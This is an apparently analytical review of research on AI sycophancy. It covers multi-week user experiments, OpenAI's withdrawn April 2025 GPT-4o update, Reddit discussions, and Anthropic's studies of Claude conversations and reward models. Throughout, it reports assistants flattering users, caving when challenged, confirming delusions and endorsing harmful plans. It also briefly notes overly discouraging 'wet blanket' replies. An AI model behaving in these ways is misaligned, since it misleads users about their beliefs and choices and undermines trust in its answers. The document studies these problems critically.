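These models explain why people become certain, but not why they like an assistant that agrees with them. A Bayesian user gets no pleasure from hearing that she is right. If she wanted the truth and could tell the two kinds of assistant apart, she would choose the honest one, because only its replies are informative. Liking needs a separate explanation, such as the self-enhancement that earlier researchers proposed for flattery. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) include a "love for flattery" in their model of spiraling, in which opinion can settle into either a delusional or an objective view, but they assume this love without explaining it.

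Real people may also not update their beliefs this way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats Bayes' rule as a standard for how far a language model's beliefs should move, not as a description of how models behave, and the same caution applies to people. Chandra and colleagues argue that if ideal reasoners can go wrong, it should be no surprise when people do. This argument is reasonable for people who reason worse but are just as willing to believe a chatbot. It doesn't hold for stubborn people, who are poor Bayesians but are hard to delude because they ignore most of what an assistant tells them.

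The experiment on warnings suggests another way that people differ from the model. In the model, a user who trusts the assistant less is also influenced less, because trust is the weight she gives its replies. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings lowered people's trust without reliably reducing how right they felt. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, suspected that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral.

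Other evidence suggests that people may be less vulnerable than the models imply. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people's decisions moved away from their initial leanings on average, even though the baseline assistant favoured those leanings. The assistant significantly pushed people with opposite leanings further apart in only one of the 30 tasks. Yet people became more confident that they had made the best decision, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. Greater confidence after a chat is therefore not enough to show that someone is spiraling. Researchers would also need to know whether the person had become surer of their initial view.

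Those short chats can't rule out a spiral that takes 100 rounds. But the simulated users could get information only from the assistant. Someone worried about vaccines can ask a doctor, whose answer is much less likely to depend on the opinion that person just voiced. Enough independent evidence could stop a spiral before the person became certain.

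## Studies over weeks and studies of free choice

Friends can tell people what a flattering assistant won't, but only if people keep confiding in them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues investigated whether an agreeable assistant makes people less inclined to confide in friends. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States between January and April 2026. In the longest study, people discussed personal problems with an assistant for three weeks.

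### Support from friends and from an assistant

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and the rest did so for a conversation with an AI chatbot. In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o and rated the support they got.

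The researchers asked about emotional support (understanding and care), esteem support (validation and recognition of strengths), certainty (confidence about what to do next), and informational support (practical advice and new perspectives). The table gives the differences as effect sizes (d).

| Kind of support | Wanted more from someone close than from AI | Got more from the sycophantic assistant than from the neutral one |
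|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

People mostly look to friends and family for understanding and reassurance, and the sycophantic assistant gave more of both than the neutral one. It didn't seem to give better information. The second study compared two assistants with each other, so it doesn't show that either gave as much support as a friend would have.

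GPT-4o tends to agree with people even when it isn't instructed to. To make the neutral assistant, the researchers had the model write a reply, then used a second step to remove any validating or affirming language. This partly addresses Cheng and colleagues' objection that people take neutral replies as approval. Removing that language may also have made the replies a little colder, even though all versions had the same instructions on tone. If so, some of the difference in emotional support came from warmth rather than agreement.

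In the third study, 592 people each named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the two assistants, and then imagined discussing it with the person they had named. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected it to take more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). In the wedding example, a user whose assistant had taken her side would expect to have to explain more to her sister and would see less need to call her.

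These are small effects on expectations, and the researchers didn't follow people into the real conversation. Everyone had also talked to an assistant first, so the neutral assistant could have lowered the effort people expected, rather than the sycophantic one raising it. A neutral assistant that sets out several perspectives may help people work out how to explain their problem.

### Three weeks of agreement

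For the fourth study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group. The sample matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. People with an assistant had 12 conversations, four a week, each at least seven turns long. The control group only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

People picked each conversation's topic from a list of 16, all of which involved doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. So, unlike in the live chat by Cheng and colleagues, an assistant that always agreed would often have agreed with a bad idea.

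The next table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the assistant for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by the assistant, relative to other people | +0.25 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
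| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | +0.11 | No |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |

Both groups were still more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the assistant, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group, on a seven-point scale. This difference appeared early and lasted through the three weeks of conversations, with little sign of growing. The researchers' wording, that users "became nearly as likely" to turn to the sycophantic assistant, wrongly suggests a gradual change.

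The statistical evidence for this effect is also fairly weak. The researchers had named four main outcomes in advance, and the sycophantic and neutral groups differed significantly only on this one. The reported p-value of 0.034 adjusts for comparing the sycophantic group with several others, but not for testing four main outcomes. A strict adjustment for both would make the result non-significant. Some readers may still be inclined to believe the effect is real because the single-conversation studies point the same way, which is reasonable.

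Satisfaction with social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is equivalent to about one person in five rating their social life a point lower. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory. Since both groups used an assistant, the comparison can't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

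Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the calculation is weak evidence for it. The gap depends partly on how understood people feel by their friends, and people who are unhappy with their social lives are likely to feel less understood. The gap and satisfaction would therefore be correlated whichever caused the other.

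The assistant could also have made people think less of the friends and relatives they were complaining about. In the separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation neither increased blame nor made people worse at taking the other person's perspective, but twelve conversations might have. In the three-week experiment, the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others.

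### What three weeks did not change

In the three-week experiment, Du and colleagues found little sign that repeated sycophantic praise led to overconfidence or unrealistic self-assessments, although they had predicted both. People in the sycophantic group were about as humble as those in the neutral group and rated themselves about as highly against the average person. If the four groups were about equal in size, a rough calculation rules out an effect on humility of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. The result is less clear for how participants rated themselves against people they knew, because the small difference was in the predicted direction (p = 0.080).

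The assistants differed in how they responded to people's views, and none was designed to give more praise at the same level of agreement, so this doesn't test the prediction directly. The result does contrast with the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which a short chat improved people's opinion of themselves. That boost may fade quickly. People may also find it harder to feel superior after discussing how they neglect their sleep than after explaining their views on immigration.

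The results on certainty help show whether agreement makes people surer of themselves or disapproval makes them less sure, which the conflict experiments left unclear. After their conversations, people who had the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their perspective than those who had the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who had the neutral one. So in personal matters, much of the gap between agreement and criticism may come from criticism. But the conflict experiments covered different topics and measured whether people felt in the right in a quarrel, which isn't the same as certainty about a perspective.

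The sycophantic group also felt about as understood by other people as the neutral group did, and spent as much time with other people. The expectation of extra effort found in the third study doesn't seem to have led to a lasting feeling that friends don't understand them.

### How far the results carry

The researchers scheduled and paid for the conversations. In ordinary use, the amount of agreement people get about personal matters ranges from far less than these participants got, for someone who mostly asks for recipes, to far more, for someone who confides in an assistant every night. These users may also respond differently from people who were given a list of topics. The researchers found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, but a sample this size can easily miss such differences when the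 overall effect is only about 0.2 standard deviations.

All the participants were in the United States. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues point out that the effects could be larger, smaller or reversed where people have different customs about asking for support. The assistants ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old.

They also kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas many current assistants do. An assistant that remembers what a user said about a difficult sister might make the user feel even better understood. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that memory alone has a large effect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more useful over successive sessions (d = 0.12), but this increase was no faster when the chatbot had a memory. People whose chatbot had a memory were at first less willing to take its advice (d = −0.35). Neither result concerns agreement,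 however. Memory could still matter if it makes the assistant more sycophantic, as Calacci's research on longer interactions suggests it might.

### Whether the appeal lasts

People in the three-week experiment didn't tire of being agreed with. After each conversation, those using the sycophantic assistant felt better, found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice than those using the neutral one. Most of these ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, but the feeling of being understood grew with both assistants, and faster with the sycophantic one.

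No other experiment described here varied agreement or praise over several weeks. The closest study varied how much an assistant behaved like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 people in the UK talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The friendliest version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the least friendly was cold and formal.

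People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly versions had fallen slightly, and ratings of the cold ones had risen at about the same rate. People never found the friendly versions significantly more helpful. Moderately friendly versions were the most popular throughout, and the friendliest put some people off, much as Yu and Rau found with high levels of validation.

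Attachment didn't fade as enjoyment did. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more interested in AI companionship at the end of the month, by about 6 points out of 100. A separate group who had talked to the assistant only once showed no such effect a month later. Sadness at the end of conversations also rose over the four weeks, and rose faster with the friendlier versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the coming separation more than steadily growing attachment.

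Kirk and colleagues also tested the assistant with and without a feature that let it remember users. People noticed the difference, rating its memory 83.6 out of 100 with the feature and 33.0 without, but the feature had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the assistant.

Feeling understood rose over time in the study of agreement but fell by 1.7 points a week in the study of friendliness, and fell faster with the friendlier versions. Agreement may keep its effect longer because it responds to whatever the user has just said, while jokes and invented feelings become repetitive. Another possible explanation is that the researchers asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the assistant and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts.

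Some of the shift towards AI advice probably happens without any deliberate sycophancy. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report an experiment with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The change depended on what they had talked about:

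| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups already differed at the start, although the researchers had assigned topics at random. This may be because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled ended up in the analysis. After the researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences, the personal and open-ended groups still shifted more than the non-personal group.

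They also measured how often ChatGPT validated people's feelings. People who received one standard deviation more validation had about twice the odds of choosing AI afterwards. This may not be an effect of validation, because they did not assign how much validation each person received. People who shared their problems more often had nearly the same increase in odds, and an assistant can only validate feelings that someone has told it about.

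A pleasant conversation doesn't necessarily leave people better off either. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 new university students. Two weeks of chatting with a highly supportive AI "friend" reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting another student did reduce it. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, told 404 Media that people feel better immediately after talking to AI. In the three-week experiment, the sycophantic assistant also did no more for people's emotional well-being than the neutral or challenging one.

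### Which assistant people choose

In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with all three assistants, which were labelled Model A, Model B and Model C. They then said which one they would most want to continue talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Based on the published test statistic, about 25% and 20% chose the other two.

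People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity. People who choose an agreeable assistant for personal matters therefore seem to want something other than better advice, and don't seem to mistake agreement for it.

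The researchers conclude that letting users pick a style is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. This seems right for the majority, but 45% of people did not choose the sycophantic assistant, so an alternative could attract many customers. Each conversation also lasted only three turns, and the month-long study of friendliness suggests that such first impressions can overstate how much people will enjoy an assistant later.

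*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used a choice with consequences and found a different result. After each chat about a decision, people said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, knowing that the researchers would honour the choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants. About 65% wanted the same one. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower after a chat with the more sycophantic version, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The share was more than 5 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o, so the model affected people's choices more than extra agreement did.

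The different choices each study offered may explain the different results. The neutral assistant in the first study had a special step to remove approval. In the second, the less sycophantic choice was an ordinary assistant, which already leaned towards the user. People may like agreement up to about the level that ordinary assistants already provide and gain nothing from more. Naveed and Fain found the same pattern in people's ratings. Rathje and colleagues' finding that people preferred sycophantic assistants to challenging ones also fits this pattern.

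If that is right, a company could lose some users by making its assistant properly neutral. Another possible explanation is the subject matter. Feeling understood probably matters more to someone describing a failing relationship than to someone estimating a tax bill, and no study here offered people the same assistants for both.

People also choose when to use an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were keener to discuss complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen to discuss moral ones. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other. Only those who had preferred the AI and got it clearly rated it above a human listener, although the transcripts showed that the AI was equally empathetic towards those who had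 wanted a person. Experiments that assign everyone an assistant may therefore underestimate how much it appeals to people who seek one out.

The most informative test would be to have people use either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant for several weeks, then stop paying them and see who keeps using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used this design with a companion chatbot and a set of word games, monitoring people for four weeks after a three-week trial. Nobody seems to have run this test yet with assistants that differ only in how much they agree.

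## What deployed assistants and their users show

When AI companies update an assistant, they can see how users rate the new version and whether users keep using it. The companies choose how much of this information to publish. The public record includes ratings that Anthropic used in training, OpenAI's explanations of an update it withdrew, Anthropic's analyses of conversations with Claude, and what users write about their assistants online.

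### What raters preferred

Early evidence that raters favour agreement came from 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and predicts how likely raters are to prefer an answer from the total weight of the features that distinguish it from the other.

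Other things being equal, both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers differed only in whether they agreed with the user, the one that agreed would win at most about 56 times in 100. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but its exact rank depended on how the researchers ran the analysis.

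"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that persuasively agreed with the user with answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic used in training Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a simple correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeing answer, because the correction came without an explanation and the agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

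Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up. Their choices therefore show that people can mistake a well-written falsehood for the truth, not that users reward an assistant for taking their side.

As Anthropic trained Claude 2 on such scores, the model's feedback on arguments leaned further towards what the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. The model was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so ratings could not be the only cause.

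*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested for sycophancy at each available stage of training, using 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so. Further training starts with imitating example replies and uses preference ratings only later, so the habit of giving way may begin before ratings are used. When the user's objection named a different answer, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

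### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions or to ones they made up for the job, whereas someone who presses the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT is usually judging a response to a question they wanted answered. In April 2025, OpenAI used these button presses in a new way to train GPT-4o, then withdrew the updated model within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made the company's model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several signals, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and more recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they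 weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because trial users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

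The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, the update flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model endorsing harmful statements. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine.

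OpenAI's two explanations differ in emphasis. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, a few days later, described several changes that might each have contributed, and called this an early assessment. Neither reports a test that removed only the new rating signal. The episode is good evidence that a company can miss sycophancy while its ratings look fine, but without such a test it is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up button caused the sycophancy.

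It is also unclear why trial users liked a model that drew so many complaints. OpenAI's first account suggests that people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. But in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people did not tire of an assistant that agreed with them. That assistant was not instructed to praise them heavily, so Yu and Rau's finding that trust falls at high levels of validation may better match what happened in April.

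Another possibility is that most people did like the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if only 1% were annoyed, that would have been five million people. OpenAI gave no figures for the trial users' ratings, so outsiders can't tell how large the preference was or how many people disliked the model.

### The protests over GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users demanded the older model back. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said that its tests found no increase in sycophancy.

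Some of these users probably missed being flattered, but OpenAI had withdrawn the most notorious version of GPT-4o more than three months earlier. GPT-5 also endorsed users about as often as GPT-4o when Cheng and colleagues tested both.

People may have missed the older model's warmth, its writing style or the routines they had built around it. They may also have resented losing it with little notice. People in Kirk and colleagues' experiment similarly seemed sadder when they were about to lose access.

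Users of other assistants become attached too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In conversations with signs of moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept "memory files" to preserve its identity across conversations. The great majority were attached to the assistant itself rather than to a character they had invented. To such users, a new model could feel like a different person even if it agreed with them just as often.

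A company could test whether flattery explains people's attachment to an old model by offering those who want it back a version with the same tone but less agreement. If they were satisfied, flattery would be an unlikely reason.

### What ChatGPT users say on Reddit

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. The posts date from July to December 2025, a period that includes the GPT-5 launch. The researchers found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, then read the discussions and sorted them into themes.

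Users described several ways of catching sycophancy, besides asking the same question in different tones:

- They noticed stock praise, such as calling every question excellent.
- They proposed ideas they knew were bad. One startup founder tried out weak business logic, and ChatGPT supported all of it.
- They gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and compared the replies.
- They compared different versions of ChatGPT.

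Deliberately proposing a bad idea is the most informative of these tests, because the user already knows what a good answer would be. Comparing assistants shows only that they differ, since the harsher one could be wrong. Comparing versions from memory is even less reliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in its April release and became too agreeable after May, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

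The complaints fall into two kinds. Some users were only irritated at having to read a compliment before the answer, and one had learned to skip the compliments automatically. Others no longer knew what to believe. One pointed out that ChatGPT told them they were correct whenever they objected, even though they were sometimes wrong. Another had been sure a project would succeed, then lost all motivation when they realised how readily ChatGPT praised everything.

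Many people tried to fix the problem themselves. They told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, asked it what they were overlooking, or worded questions to hide the answer they hoped for. One user advised asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether a banana had made you ill. Others switched to another assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

But some users valued the same behaviour. Some people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation said that ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and some credited it with saving their lives. One user who worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking help took courage.

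That last reply validates a person's effort without endorsing any claim or plan. An assistant could keep giving such replies and still correct a user's mistakes, so the people who praised ChatGPT and those who complained about it were not always talking about the same behaviour. In other cases their views do conflict. One user worried that ChatGPT encouraged isolated people to drop friends who were trying to help them, and those people might well describe its replies as supportive.

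Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, and that sycophancy could be therapeutic under professional supervision. The posts support only the claim that some people feel it helps them, because the researchers did not measure anyone's health and had no comparison group.

The study also can't show how common each view is. The researchers estimated that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. They counted words from a list of emotional terms, a method that could easily mistake a sarcastic "great" for praise. People who post are also unusual, because they have noticed the behaviour and cared enough to write about it. Most of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* didn't notice it.

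### Personal advice from Claude

Records of ordinary conversations include people who never notice an assistant's flattery or agreement, or never complain about it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of these someone asked what they should do in their own life. Of those 38,000 conversations, about a quarter were about health, another quarter about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

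A Claude model then graded each conversation for sycophancy. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed outright that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

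These rates can't be compared with the much higher ones in Cheng and colleagues' test of 11 models because that test counted any explicit approval, deserved or not, while Anthropic's counted only excessive agreement. The grader had to judge what was excessive from the user's account alone. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also designed the test and used another Claude model as the grader, though staff checked a small number of the grades by hand.

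Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and Anthropic suggests that this helps explain the high rate of sycophancy about relationships. However, if pushback had the same effect on every topic, this difference would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point. Pushback may have a larger effect in relationship conversations, but something else about relationship advice probably matters too.

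The comparison also partly reflects how Anthropic defined sycophancy. The definition includes failing to keep a position when challenged, which Claude can do only if someone pushes back, so conversations with pushback can count as sycophantic in one more way than other conversations.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship problems for training its next models. To test the new models, it had them continue real conversations from partway through, as if they had written the earlier replies, in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other topics. In one case, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. An older model changed its verdict under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed to the anxious thoughts the user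 had described.

This was a demanding test because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, and it says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data. Transcripts also don't show whether users followed Claude's advice or whether it turned out well.

### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

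Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closer to studying the effect on users. They looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, lead them to moral judgments that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. In the December sample, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. This label covers what could happen, so a conversation in which Claude confirmed someone's delusion qualified even if nobody could tell what the person believed afterwards.

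The researchers looked more closely at about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, and Claude rarely invented facts outright. In some of the worst cases, users described ordinary events as signs that someone was watching them, and Claude confirmed their suspicions. Most of these conversations escalated as users asked for approval, received it and added to their theories. This resembles the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but it isn't clear what these people would have believed without Claude.

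The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than coding sessions.

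Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't their own. According to Anthropic, people tend to like these exchanges in the moment but rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them.

This contrast partly results from the method. The researchers identified adopted beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and harmful actions from ones such as "you made me do stupid things". Users are likely to press thumbs-up just after thanking Claude and thumbs-down just after blaming it. People who regretted an action but never told Claude would not appear in the harmful-action group.

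A thumbs-up can also have many causes. Users were rating whole conversations, some with dozens of replies, so someone might have given a thumbs-up for a well-drafted letter and ignored the flattery around it. Nobody saw a more candid reply to the same message for comparison. Most people never rate a conversation, so the ratings overrepresent those that went very well or very badly.

The researchers then tested whether a reward model would also favour such replies. They used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit them, for example by prompting an assistant to make a moral decision for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a standard reward model selected the ones it scored highest. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share that were potentially harmful. Users seemed to like these replies, but the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them much. This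 differs from the 2023 results on hard misconceptions, although the two tests used different models and different kinds of question.

### Sycophancy in current models

Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. Yet among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to mislead rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both can be true because the mix of rated conversations may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users may have fewer failed coding sessions to complain about, so troubling personal conversations make up more of what they rate. Users may also have become more willing to discuss such problems. The rise began to steepen around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the company could not determine the cause.

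Sycophancy seems to have kept declining in newer models. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Both are worth measuring, since an assistant that is too quick to criticise could also mislead people.

The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cyberattacks, resistance to misuse and several other risks. It does not mention sycophancy, but this omission isn't evidence either way about how much the model flatters people. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. The tests use deliberately difficult cases, and the company warns that the scores don't measure how often problems occur in typical use.

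Independent tests suggest progress is uneven. In Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini did better than older models on conflicts but still usually sided with users' stated opinions.

Results for default assistants, such as the finding that GPT-4o did not make people's political views significantly more extreme, may not hold for a model that OpenAI or Anthropic has since trained differently. Changes to the default matter less for experiments in which researchers instructed a model to agree, because the researchers set the amount of agreement themselves. But those results could also change if newer models agree more skilfully. Rathje and colleagues found that attitudes moved when assistants supplied facts, and a more capable model can probably find better facts for whichever side the user is on.
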